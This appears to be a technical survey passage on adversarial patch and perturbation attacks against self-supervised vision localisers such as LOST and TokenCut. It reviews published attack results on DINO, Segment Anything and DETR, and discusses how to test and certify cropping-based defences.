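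*Task-agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that on RESISC-45 the share of patch pixels the detector found fell only from 99.8% to 98.8% under BPDA. Accuracy in the table fell by 6 to 9 points. Xu and colleagues observed that the missed pixels, especially those along the patch's border, could influence the result. An attack can therefore succeed even when the detector finds nearly all the patch pixels.

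### The nine-token example under attack

An invented example shows how the rules for choosing a box respond to one strange token. It is arithmetic on the nine-token image used earlier to explain LOST and TokenCut, not an experiment on a real network. The object fills tokens 1, 2 and 3 in the top row, and the background fills the rest. A patch covers tile 9, in the bottom right corner, and gives its token a similarity of −0.5 to every other token. The other similarities do not change.

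In LOST's graph, each object token has a degree of 3, and the five remaining background tokens each have a degree of 5. Token 9 is connected only to itself, so its degree is 1. It becomes the seed because its degree is the lowest. No other token is similar to it, so the set S and the mask contain only token 9, whatever the value of k. LOST returns a 16 by 16 pixel box around the patch, with a coverage of zero.

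The normalised cut still favours the object. The table leaves out negligible terms and gives the last column in multiples of ε, the weight of 0.00001 between dissimilar tokens.

| Set A (set B is the rest) | C(A, B) | C(A, V) | C(B, V) | Ncut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (the object) | 18ε | 9 | 26 | 2.7ε |
| 1, 2, 3, 9 (object and patch) | 20ε | 10 | 25 | 2.8ε |
| 9 (the patch) | 8ε | 1 | 34 | 8.2ε |

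Separating the patch cuts only 8 weak connections, compared with 18 for the object. But the normalised cut divides by the total weight of each side, which is 9 for the object, because its three tokens are connected to each other, and 1 for the patch, which has only its connection to itself to count.

TokenCut doesn't compare these divisions directly, and its eigenvector gives a less reassuring result. Up to a common factor, the values are 1 for the object tokens, −0.37 for the background and 0.21 for the patch. The mean over all tokens is 0.15, so the patch is grouped with the object. This does no harm when the patch is in the bottom row, because TokenCut keeps only the connected area around the token with the largest value. If the patch were on tile 5, directly below the object, the box would grow to include the top two rows, and the region fraction would rise from one third to two thirds.

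This does not show that TokenCut is robust, because the example holds the other eight tokens fixed. A patch on one tile can change the features of all the others through self-attention.

Suppose the patch also raises the similarity between object and background from −0.5 to 0.3, above TokenCut's threshold of 0.2. Fifteen strong connections now join the object to the background. Separating the object gives a normalised cut of 0.99, while separating the patch gives about 0.00008. In the new eigenvector, the patch has a value of 64 and every other token has −1, so TokenCut boxes the patch alone, as LOST does. The attack has to change more features than it did for LOST, but it can still come from a single tile.

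### Testing one component at a time

When an attack on the whole system fails, the tester can't tell which part resisted it or whether the attack was poor. Chou and colleagues therefore attacked the components of their own defence separately.

SentiNet detects patches that work on many different images. It uses Grad-CAM, a kind of class-activation map, to find the region that most influences the label. It then pastes this region onto 100 clean test images and counts how many receive that label. To rule out regions that merely hide the objects, it also pastes on a meaningless pattern of the same shape and records the classifier's confidence. If the region changes many labels and the meaningless pattern leaves confidence high, the region is probably an attack.

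In the first tests, Chou and colleagues attacked the map, which is differentiable. When they could perturb the whole image, they made the map look identical to one they had chosen. With perturbations limited to one area, the map stayed near that area, and they failed to make it appear in the opposite corner. They considered the first result outside their threat model, which allows only patches, but it would matter more than the second for a defence against small perturbations.

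The second result may not carry over to these localisers either. Chou and colleagues used VGG-16, a convolutional network in which a position in the last layers depends mainly on nearby pixels, whereas self-attention lets a position depend on pixels anywhere in the image.

They then optimised patches to change the label and shrink the map at once, using a weighted sum like J above. For each value of the weight α, they made 40 patches and tried each on 100 ImageNet images. The better a patch fooled the classifier, the more visible it tended to be on the map. At the best weight, about 10% of the attempts achieved both aims.

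Chou and colleagues conclude that the two aims conflict, and their curves support this. But the 10% is an average for patches meant to work on any image. A patch optimised for one photograph could do better, and they acknowledge that such patches may challenge SentiNet. They also dismissed attacks on the region-proposal step after inspecting the algorithm, but did not test any such attack.

That step uses Selective Search, which took 1.9 of the system's 2.5 seconds per image. Chou and colleagues kept it partly for security, because earlier work had shown that an attacker can fully control the position and size of the regions that a neural network proposes. Selective Search was not tested against such an attack, but a localiser based on DINO needs to be, because it is also a neural network.

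For a cropping defence, the component tests could run in this order:

1. Attack the token features alone, and measure how far they can move towards those of another image.
2. Attack the box alone, once for each of the three ways of changing it, and record coverage and region fraction.
3. Fix the true box by hand and attack the classifier inside it.
4. Attack the complete system, starting from the most successful images of the earlier steps.

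If the second test often succeeds but the fourth rarely does, the combined attack may be badly optimised. Low coverage should nearly always make the classifier fail, unless it can predict the label from the background.

### Checks that expose a weak test

An attack can fail because the defence is good or because the attacker's search for an adversarial input got stuck. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that point to a stuck search, and all of them apply to a cropping defence.

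| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack does more damage than PGD | PGD can take the same step and then improve on it |
| An attack without gradients does more damage than one with them | The gradients are probably misleading |
| Trying 100,000 or more random perturbations finds a failure that PGD missed | PGD should find it more easily |
| A larger epsilon or patch does no more damage | The attacker has gained options and lost none |
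| Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the changes | The attacker could replace the whole image |

The easiest remedy is to run the attack for longer and from more starting points. The same paper used between 100 and 10,000 steps, continuing until the attack stopped improving. For patch attacks, a restart should also change the patch's position. A 32 by 32 patch has 37,249 possible positions in a 224 by 224 image, which is too many to optimise separately, but a grid of 49 non-overlapping positions covers the whole image.

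An attack's step size also affects its strength. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on networks that label every pixel. One network, trained to be robust, had an average intersection over union of 49.63% on clean street photographs. An attack reduced this to 45.29% with a step size of 0.001 and to 20.80% with a step size of 0.003. The most damaging single attack reduced it to 0.64%, and choosing the most damaging of the ten for each photograph reduced it to 0.02%. Different networks were vulnerable to different attacks, so no single attack could have replaced all ten.

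A test also needs several losses, particularly for a localiser like FOUND that gives each token a probability. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. With two possible answers, its gradient with respect to the network's raw score has size 1 − p. The attack therefore works mostly on tokens it has already flipped. A flipped token with p = 0.01 has a weight of 0.99, while a token that is still correct, with p = 0.9, has a weight of only 0.1.

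Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, found this problem in attacks on segmentation networks. One of their remedies leaves the flipped pixels out of the loss. Another uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, whose gradient goes to zero as p does. On one of their own robust networks, with an epsilon of 12, an earlier attack left 56.6% of the pixels correct after 300 steps. Leaving out the flipped pixels reduced this to 31.5% in the same number of steps, and taking the worst result from three attacks reduced it to 28.1%.

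Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacks without gradients when a loss is hard to differentiate. Such attacks suit the box because the tester can compute its coverage exactly by running the localiser. A simple version changes part of the patch at random and keeps the change if coverage falls. At the speeds reported earlier, 10,000 attempts on one image would take about two and a half minutes with LOST but nearly seven hours with TokenCut, so a tester may need to use fewer attempts or smaller images for TokenCut.

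Comparing BPDA with the full gradient is another quick check for masked gradients. If a system has none, BPDA's approximation shouldn't do better than the full gradient. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) applied this check to models that sample and crop parts of an image, and the full gradient always did better. It used only two pictures, a panda and a frog, so the result is weak evidence that those models don't mask gradients. For LOST or TokenCut, the full gradient through the box is zero, so BPDA should do much better.

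A builder who responds to these tests by training the system on attacked images also has to generate those images with a strong attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

The results should include both accuracy and coverage under attack for each image. When the label is wrong, high coverage suggests that the classifier failed, and low coverage suggests that the localiser did. A correct label with low coverage means the attack has removed the object and the classifier has guessed from what was left, so a slightly better attack would probably succeed. The same table should include the region fraction, because coverage stays at 100% when an attack enlarges the box.

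Averages can hide failures on small objects. Halmosi and colleagues found that attacks often erased small objects completely while large ones partly survived. For one of the networks trained by Croce and colleagues, intersection over union under attack was 32.79% when they pooled the pixels of each class over all images, but only 13.20% when they averaged it image by image. Cropping should also save the most computation on small objects, so a builder should report coverage under attack separately for small, medium and large objects.

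## How easily localisers have been fooled in experiments

No published study seems to have run a white-box attack on LOST, TokenCut or a defence built on either, so the evidence comes indirectly from attacks on the networks that supply the features, on other systems that outline objects, and on the attention between tokens. Most of these systems have a trained output layer on top of the features, and the experiments measure how often its output is wrong. LOST and TokenCut have no such layer and compute the box from the similarities between an image's tokens, so a result carries over only if the attack also changes those similarities.

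### Small perturbations of DINOv2's features

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, attacked eight versions of DINOv2, covering four sizes with and without register tokens, which are extra tokens that belong to no tile and remove artefacts from the attention maps. They used white-box PGD with 30 steps and an epsilon of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and limited the root-mean-square change to about 2.55 brightness levels. The attack minimised the cosine similarity between the features of the original and altered images, without using labels or an output layer. On ImageNet, this similarity fell from 1 to between 0.01 and 0.12.

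Pulfer and colleagues also trained linear output layers on the features, one to classify ImageNet images and one to label every pixel in images from ADE20K, a dataset of annotated scenes. They attacked each complete system through its own output layer. The table gives the results for the versions without registers, with segmentation measured by average intersection over union.

| DINOv2 size | Feature similarity under attack: original, repaired | Accuracy (%): clean, attacked, attacked and repaired | Segmentation (%): clean, attacked, attacked and repaired |
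|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.09, 0.93 | 80.0, 0.0, 31.9 | 41.0, 2.8, 24.6 |
| Base | 0.05, 0.92 | 83.4, 0.0, 50.0 | 45.1, 3.1, 23.4 |
| Large | 0.06, 0.89 | 85.5, 0.3, 62.9 | 45.1, 4.5, 21.2 |
| Giant | 0.12, 0.89 | 85.2, 0.3, 63.1 | 46.6, 4.7, 23.3 |

The repair adds ten learned tokens to the network's input and leaves its parameters unchanged. The tokens are trained to keep a clean image's features unchanged and to restore an attacked image's features to those of its clean version. Training took 1,600 images and fewer than 200 steps, and the repair lowered clean accuracy by half a point on average.

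The recovered accuracy is probably too optimistic, because the tests used attacks computed on the network without the ten tokens, which the defender keeps secret. Pulfer and colleagues call these attacks white-box because the attacker knows the network, but the attacks are not adaptive. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train similar tokens, since they need so little training, and use them to make a stronger attack.

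DINOv2 is not unusually vulnerable to this kind of attack. The same kind of attack reduced feature similarity to 0.16 for the base version of DeiT-III, trained with labels, and to −0.02 for the base version of OpenCLIP, trained with captions.

### From changed features to a changed box

A similarity of 0.09 means the attack has turned the features by about 85 degrees. This would ruin a linear output layer, which depends on the original directions, but it doesn't necessarily move the box that LOST or TokenCut produces.

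Suppose an object token has the vector (1, 0) and a background token has (−0.5, 0.87), so that their similarity is −0.5, as in the nine-token example. If an attack turns both by 85 degrees in the same direction, each has a similarity of only 0.09 with its original vector, but their similarity to each other is still −0.5. LOST and TokenCut would return the same box as before. If the attack instead gave all tokens nearly the same vector, LOST would connect every pair and return the whole image. If it turned the tokens in different directions, the box could be almost anywhere in the image.

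Comparing each token with its original cannot show whether an attack turned all the tokens together. A tester would have to compare the attacked image's tokens with each other. An attack seems unlikely to turn them all together by accident, but Pulfer and colleagues did not measure this. Their attack also targeted the network's output features, whereas LOST and TokenCut normally use the keys.

The repair does not guarantee a stable box either. A similarity of 0.93 corresponds to a turn of about 22 degrees. If two tokens each turn that far towards the other, the angle between them shrinks by about 43 degrees. The object and background tokens in the example would then be 77 degrees apart instead of 120, and their similarity would rise to 0.23. This is above LOST's threshold of 0 and TokenCut's threshold of 0.2, so both methods would connect the object to the background. Since 0.93 is an average,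 some tokens may turn further.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested whether such attacks also mislead output layers the attacker has not considered. They attacked 18 networks, including DINO and DINOv2, using PGD for 50 steps with an epsilon of 8 and the same root-mean-square change as in *Robustness Tokens*. One altered image could mislead both a classifier and a segmentation layer built on the same network. Attacks computed for one of these tasks did more damage to that task but had limited effect on the other.

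In a cropping defence, an attack on the classifier alone may therefore leave the localiser mostly intact, even if both use the same network. A tester also needs to attack the features, because a box that stays stable under a classifier attack is weak evidence of robustness.

### Attacks on the original DINO

Most recent attacks target DINOv2, but the original DINO usually gives better boxes. Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) were the first to study how well the original resists attack, in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*. They used white-box PGD on classifiers built on its small and base versions, which correctly labelled 76.8% and 77.9% of clean ImageNet images. With an epsilon of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 7.7 brightness levels, accuracy fell to 0.0% for both. The accuracy of a base-size transformer trained with labels fell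 from 80.2% to 0.7%, so learning without labels gave DINO no useful protection.

With an epsilon of 0.001, the two DINO classifiers kept 49.6% and 56.8% accuracy. This perturbation is about a quarter of a brightness level, so saving the picture as an ordinary file would round it away.

The attacks also transferred between networks. A perturbation computed on the base DINO reduced the small one's accuracy to 5.2%, and one computed on the small DINO reduced the base one's to 12.5%. Keeping the localiser's version secret therefore gives little protection. Perturbations from the base DINO also reduced the label-trained transformer to 31.4%, without any access to it, while perturbations from that transformer left the DINO classifiers at 47 to 48%. The same perturbation could therefore harm both the localiser and the classifier in a cropping defence, although these tests measured labels, not boxes.

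Rando and colleagues tried to protect DINO with little compute by retraining only the output layers and leaving the transformer fixed. Training on freshly computed attacks worked for small perturbations but failed for larger ones, because the transformer's features no longer separated attacked images of different classes. Training on a fixed set of attacked images did better, with an average accuracy of 87.3% on a task with nine broad classes, but the test attacks targeted the undefended classifier.

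This remedy is not available for LOST or TokenCut, because their only trained part is DINO itself. FOUND has a small trained layer that a builder could train on attacked images, but the failure at larger perturbations suggests that the benefit would be limited.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven networks trained without labels with one trained on labels. They mostly used ResNet-50 networks and kept the features fixed while training the parts that classified, segmented or detected objects. The table gives the clean score, then the score under attack, for three of the networks. The scores are accuracy for ImageNet, mean intersection over union for segmentation and mean average precision for detection.

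| Training | ImageNet (%) | Segmentation, PASCAL VOC (%) | Detection of people, INRIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.3, 34.2 | 77.0, 18.9 | 87.6, 22.0 |
| MoCoV3, another label-free method | 74.6, 40.5 | 76.2, 19.9 | 87.3, 18.5 |
| With labels | 76.1, 34.5 | 74.2, 16.5 | 86.1, 18.0 |

Most of the label-free networks lost less accuracy on ImageNet than the label-trained one, but the advantage largely disappeared in segmentation and detection. These tasks are closer to a localiser's because they also depend on where the object is. The ImageNet scores under attack are averages over several attack methods, so accuracy under the most damaging one would be lower than the table shows.

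Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the components added for segmentation and detection may be the weak point. If so, the result is little evidence of how easily LOST and TokenCut can be fooled, since they have no such components. The networks tested also differ from those localisers usually use. Siméoni and colleagues got much worse boxes from LOST with a ResNet-50 than with a transformer, and Çağatan and colleagues found that DINO was more robust as a transformer than as a ResNet.

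### Segment Anything at one brightness level

Segment Anything, which is not a label-free localiser, has a similar weak point. Its image encoder converts the picture into features, and a second component uses them to outline the object at a point or in a box that the user marks. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, attacked only the encoder, maximising the distance between the features of the original and altered images. They did this without knowing which point the user would mark.

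The test used 100 photographs from ADE20K, with 589 outlined objects, and 100 steps of an improved version of PGD. The table gives the average intersection over union between Segment Anything's outline and the true one. The universal attack applies one perturbation, computed on 100 other photographs, to every test image.

| Largest change per pixel value | Perturbation made for each image (%) | Universal perturbation (%) |
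|---|---|---|
| None | 59.86 | 59.86 |
| 1 level | 16.71 | 58.98 |
| 2 levels | 11.63 | 45.09 |
| 4 levels | 9.42 | 20.08 |
| 8 levels | 7.33 | 11.24 |

Changing each pixel value by at most one level out of 255 was enough to ruin most outlines. A universal perturbation, which is the same for every image, had to be larger, but an attacker has to compute it only once. The attacks affected small and medium objects most, while some large, uniform areas survived the one-level change.

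Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, reported milder damage. On 11,186 images from Segment Anything's training data, the average intersection over union was 95.4% without an attack and fell by at most 35.2 points with changes of up to 8 levels. Their attacks ran for only 10 steps. Segment Anything offers several outlines for a point, and they scored the one closest to the true outline. Croce and Hein used the outline that Segment Anything itself ranked highest, which is closer to what a deployed system would do.

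Huang and colleagues also tested accidental damage such as noise, fog and blur. Even at the highest severity, most types lowered the score by less than 12%. A builder who tests a localiser only on blurred or noisy photographs could therefore greatly overestimate how well it would resist an attacker.

Neither study shows that a perturbation of one brightness level would make LOST fail. Segment Anything's features pass through a trained component that may tolerate less change than LOST's comparison between tokens. However, that component can return an almost empty outline when it finds no object, whereas LOST always returns a box.

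### Perturbations aimed at relations between tokens

The closest published attack to one on a token graph is by Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*. It targets the table of attention weights between image tokens in the last layer. If A_rc is the attention from token r to token c in the clean image and A′_rc is the attention in the altered image, the attack minimises the average of

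A_rc · A′_rc

over all pairs of image tokens, added up over the attention heads. The product is largest where a strong connection stays strong, so the attack weakens the connections that mattered most and moves the attention to tokens that received little before. It leaves out the class token and needs no label.

This attack alone changed the label for 86.4% of test images on a base-size vision transformer, using 250 steps and changes of at most 2 levels. An attack on the output features succeeded for 97.9%, and the two combined succeeded for 98.4%. PGD with access to the labels reached 99.9%.

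The 86.4% is surprisingly high because the label normally depends on the class token, and the attack ignores that token's own attention. The perturbation must have changed much more than the attention it targeted, probably including features in earlier layers. Silva and colleagues also found that attacking attention worked better against tasks that need fine spatial detail, such as segmentation, while attacking the output features worked better against classification.

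Part of this should carry over to LOST and TokenCut, but they compare keys with each other, while attention compares queries with keys. A perturbation could therefore redirect the attention by changing the queries, without moving the box. But each token's query and key come from the same vector, so an attack strong enough to rearrange the attention would probably change the keys too. Nobody seems to have checked this by running LOST on the altered images.

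### How one patch captures the attention of every token

In a patch attack, the attacker directly controls only a few tokens. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues explained in *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) how just one of those tokens can still affect all the others.

Each token divides its attention according to the dot products of its query with all the keys. In many trained transformers, the queries lie close together, the keys lie close together, and the two groups are far apart. If a patch moves its key towards the group of queries, that key becomes the best match for nearly all of them.

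A small example shows the effect, using two numbers per vector and omitting the usual division by √d. Suppose every query is (5, 0), object keys are (−1, 2) and background keys are (−1, −2). Every product of a query and a key is then −5, so each of the 197 tokens in a 224-pixel image receives about 0.5% of the attention. If a patch changes its key to (1, 0), its product with every query becomes 5. After the softmax, the patch receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 196e⁻⁵), or about 99%, of every token's attention.

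Lovisotto and colleagues identified three conditions that make this easier: vectors with many dimensions, inputs whose average is far from zero, and large weights in the matrices that produce the queries and keys. Trained networks tend to meet all three. In the first layer of the base-size vision transformer, training raised the most that the combined matrices can stretch a vector from a factor of 0.80 to 60.96.

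Ordinary gradient attacks tend to miss this weakness. The softmax hardly responds to small changes when some of its inputs are much larger than others, so the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, therefore targets the products of queries and keys before the softmax. It adds a term to the usual classification loss that raises either the average product of the patch's key with all queries or only its product with the class token's query.

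They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner, which covers exactly one tile. The table gives accuracy after 250 steps of PGD with momentum. The last column uses the version aimed at the class token. DeiT is a vision transformer trained on more heavily altered images.

| Network | Patch area (%) | Clean (%) | Ordinary attack (%) | With attention loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
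| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 80.6 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT, tiny | 0.5 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT, base | 0.5 | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT, base, 384-pixel images | 0.17 | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT, tiny | 0.5 | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT, base | 0.5 | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT, base, 384-pixel images | 0.17 | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

A patch covering 0.5% of the image reduced accuracy to zero on the two smallest transformers. The ordinary attack with momentum was already enough to do this to the tiny ViT, so the attention loss made a clearer difference on the base-size ViT with 384-pixel images. The base-size DeiT was much more robust, and adding the attention loss had little effect on it. All these networks were trained with labels, so DINO, which was trained without them, could resemble either the vulnerable networks or the robust one.

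Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked DETR, an object detector that processes convolutional features with a transformer. They placed a 64 by 64 pixel patch near the top left corner of each of 100 MS-COCO images, where it covered less than 0.64% of the image. For the DETR built on a ResNet-101, mean average precision fell from 54.41 to 31.76 with the ordinary loss and to 2.07 with the attention loss added. For the one built on a ResNet-50, it fell from 53.00 to 21.03. The scores exclude detections that mostly overlap the patch, so the patch had suppressed the detection of objects elsewhere in the image.

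The attention loss alone, on only the transformer's first layer and with no term for the detector's output, brought the ResNet-101 version of DETR down to 2.05. This result is the strongest evidence that a small background patch can disrupt a system that locates objects. But DETR learned from labelled boxes, and the attack made it miss objects. A localiser that always returns a box would have to fail in some other way.

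### What a captured key does to LOST

The two-number example shows a plausible way for LOST to fail. Before the attack, two keys have a product of 5 if both come from the object or both from the background, and −3 if one comes from each, so LOST can separate the object from the background. The captured key, (1, 0), has a product of −1 with every other key, so its token is connected only to itself. LOST then picks that token as the seed and places the box on it, as in the earlier nine-token attack. In TokenCut's graph, the captured key has a cosine of about −0.45 with the other keys, so each of its connections to them gets only the tiny weight ε.

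This example uses a single attention head, but LOST and TokenCut join the keys of all heads. Suppose there are six heads with the same numbers, and the patch, which started as a background token, captures only one. Its combined product with another background token is 5 × 5 − 1 = 24, so LOST still connects the two. With these numbers, the patch would have to capture all six heads to become isolated, though a larger shift of the key could require fewer.

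Attention-Fool combines the heads with a smooth maximum, which favours capturing a few heads completely over changing all of them slightly. This helps to change a label but may not change the joined keys enough to move a box. An attacker targeting LOST or TokenCut would do better to use the combined similarity directly. The published attack may therefore transfer poorly even if these localisers are vulnerable to attacks on their keys.

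### Patches that attract only part of the attention

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, proposed a similar attack in the same year. It first chooses the tile that receives the most attention in the network's fifth layer. It then optimises the pixels in that tile to increase both the classification error and the attention that all tokens give to it:

J = J_CE + 0.002 · Σ a_p

where J_CE is the classification error and a_p is the attention to the chosen tile p, added up over tokens, heads and layers. When the gradients of the two terms conflict, the attack removes the conflicting part.

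Changing one of the 196 tiles in each of 2,500 ImageNet images left the small DeiT 16.31 points less accurate than a ResNet-50. Under a small perturbation, with an epsilon of 0.001, it was 18.70 points more accurate than the same ResNet-50. A network's resistance to one threat model is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to the other.

Patch-Fool increases the attention weights after the softmax, where the gradient can be very small. When Lovisotto and colleagues used its loss with a patch fixed in the corner, the base-size ViT kept 17.5% accuracy, compared with 0.1% under Attention-Fool. Their test left out Patch-Fool's choice of tile, so it compares only the losses. For a cropping defence, the fixed corner is often the more relevant case, because the most influential tile may well lie on the object.

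Fu and colleagues also compared attention maps under the two threat models. PGD with an epsilon of 0.003 hardly changed the maps in the small DeiT, but Patch-Fool clearly altered them. The PGD attack targeted only the label, so this result supports the earlier point that an attacker can fool the classifier without disturbing the localiser.

Even a patch that changes the label may attract only part of the network's attention. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained the small DeiT and a ResNet-50 in the same way, then attacked a single 16 by 16 tile for up to 10,000 steps. The patch fooled DeiT on 61.5% of the images and the ResNet on 30.6%. Attacking four tiles raised these rates to 100% and 87.2%.

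They also computed which pixels most influenced the score for the correct label. When one tile was attacked, the most influential pixel lay inside it in 8.3% of cases for DeiT and 0.17% for the ResNet. The patch attracted far more attention in DeiT, but the strongest attention usually stayed on the object. A localiser that follows the strongest attention might therefore withstand many attacks that target only the label. LOST is more vulnerable because a single token can become the seed without attracting most of the attention.

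In a related test, the patch fooled the tiny DeiT about equally often wherever it was placed, but it worked best on a ResNet-18 when placed near the centre. A transformer-based localiser may therefore be vulnerable to patches far from the object, which the crop is supposed to remove.

### Newer systems that held up better

*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a less discouraging result for detectors that use features from pre-trained networks to recognise AI-generated images. When the features came from DINOv2, neither white-box PGD nor the paper's own attack succeeded more than 62% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to DINOv2's object-centred features and register tokens.

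The register tokens are a doubtful explanation, since Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks changed the features even more in the versions that had them. The task may matter more, because an attacker has only one wrong answer to aim for against a detector of generated images, but 999 against a classifier with 1,000 labels. In the same tests, attacks on the network's output features did less damage than attacks on the linear layer that follows. A large change in the features can therefore leave the final answer intact, and it could also leave a localiser's box intact.

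The other result concerns RF-DETR, an object detector based on DINO features. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tested it against AdvPatch, a patch attack designed to hide people. RF-DETR kept an average precision of 72.74% without a defence and 89.24% with the paper's own. These scores use a single overlap threshold of 0.5 to decide whether a box is correct, while the DETR scores average over several thresholds, so the two are not directly comparable. RF-DETR was also trained on labelled boxes. Its 72.74% is for one attack, and a patch designed to capture its attention could lower the score further.

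## Keeping the defence sound when the box may be wrong

A double-masking certificate computed on a crop holds only for that crop. In the running example, 45 pairs of masks can certify the 123 by 123 pixel crop against any 32-pixel patch, but the attacker may be able to change the crop. If a patch in the background moves the box to the opposite corner, the classifier receives pixels that none of the 45 tests included.

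In PATCHCURE, Xiang and colleagues define certified robustness as M(x′) = M(x) = y for every image x′ that the attacker can make from x, where y is the true label. For a cropping defence, M has to be the whole system, including the localiser g. Let A(x) be the set of images the attacker can make, and B(x) the set of boxes that g returns for them. The system is safe on x if

f(D(crop(x′, b))) = y for every x′ in A(x) and every b in B(x)

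The defence must therefore be right for every box the attacker can cause. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because the pixels that produce a certain box may not be the ones that fool the classifier inside it. But it lets a tester first find the possible boxes and then certify the classifier on each.

The same problem has already invalidated published certificates. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, examined cascades, which try several classifiers in a fixed order and output the first label that comes with a certificate against small perturbations. Each classifier's certificate is correct, but a perturbation can change which classifier answers:

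| Image | First classifier | Second classifier | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "dog", no certificate | "cat", certified | "cat", certified |
| Attacked | "dog", certified | "cat", no certificate | "dog", certified |

The cascade changes its label even though neither classifier does. Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this and tested it on cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It succeeded on up to 88% of the images that a cascade had labelled correctly and certified. In the worst case, a cascade had a certified accuracy of 97% but an accuracy of 11% under attack. The cascades were almost always less robust than their best single member. A weighted vote avoids the problem because every classifier votes on every image, and Mangal and colleagues prove that its certificate is sound.

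*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) found that some earlier defences chose a noise level for each image and then certified the answer without accounting for that choice. A localiser selects pixels rather than classifiers, but a defence that used one would make the same mistake if it certified its answer without accounting for the selection.

### A small fixed set of crops

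The simplest way to limit B(x) is to allow only a few crops, fixed before the system receives any image. The localiser's box then only determines which crop the system uses. If the tester certifies the image on every allowed crop, the attacker gains nothing by changing which one is used.

Certification takes 45 pairs of masks for each crop of 123 by 123 pixels, so four crops take 180 pairs and nine take 405. It takes at least fifteen crops, with 675 pairs, to exceed the 666 pairs for the full image. In use, the first round still takes 10 passes, because the system processes only one crop.

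The greater difficulty is that every crop must show enough of the object. Four 123-pixel crops in the corners of a 224-pixel image all share only the central 22 by 22 pixels. An object in the top left corner is missing from the bottom right crop, so the tester can't certify the image, even if the localiser would never choose that crop.

Crops that overlap more do not solve this. Suppose the nine crops are offset from the centre by −10, 0 or 10 pixels horizontally and vertically. Each contains at least 84% of a centred 123-pixel object, so certification may well succeed. But a single fixed crop of 143 pixels would contain the entire object and all nine crops, and it would need 136 pairs instead of 405.

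A localiser cannot raise certified accuracy under this scheme. An image counts as certified only if all K crops pass, so a system that always used one fixed crop from the K would certify at least as many images, with only 45 pairs and no localiser. The localiser can still improve accuracy on clean images. To improve certified accuracy, the builder has to prove that the attacker can make the localiser choose only some of the crops on a given image. If only two of the fourteen were possible, 90 pairs would be enough, and the two could differ from image to image.

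### Bounding the box by median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to prove how far a box can move. The system runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and takes the median of each box coordinate. The median works better here than the mean because a few copies with the box on the wrong side of the image can shift the mean a long way.

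Let h_p(x) be the value below which a coordinate falls in a fraction p of the noisy copies, so that p = 0.5 gives the median. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < ε,

h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x)

where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ), and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ. Because of it, a small perturbation can only slightly change the probability that a coordinate falls below any given value.

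Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The median on the attacked image then stays between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles on the clean image. Suppose the 7.5th percentile of a box's left edge is at pixel 30 and the 92.5th percentile of its right edge is at pixel 193. If the top and bottom edges have the same limits, the outermost box is 163 pixels wide and high.

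A defence can crop to the outermost box rather than the median box, which gives it a guaranteed safety margin instead of a guess. The theorem also works in reverse, from the attacked image to the clean one, so the outermost box computed on the attacked image always contains the median box of the clean image. If that median box covers the object, the crop does too.

It does not yet guarantee the label, because the attacker can still move the edges of the outermost box. Its left edge can be anywhere between the 0.2nd percentile and the median of the clean image. The builder could round the edges outwards to a coarse grid, which leaves a finite number of crops to certify. If each of the four edges can land on two grid lines, there are 16 possible crops. At 45 pairs each, they need 720 pairs, which is more than the full image needs, and larger crops need more. If one edge is certain to stay on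 a single grid line, there are only eight crops, which need 360 pairs.

The threat model is also very narrow. ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. In a 224 by 224 colour image, an evenly spread ‖δ‖₂ of 0.36 changes each value by about a quarter of a brightness level. The usual epsilon of 8 levels allows a norm about 34 times as large, and turning a 32 by 32 patch from black to white requires one about 154 times as large. Median smoothing therefore does not bound the box against the patches that double-masking is meant to stop. A builder can't simply combine the two certificates, because they cover different attackers.

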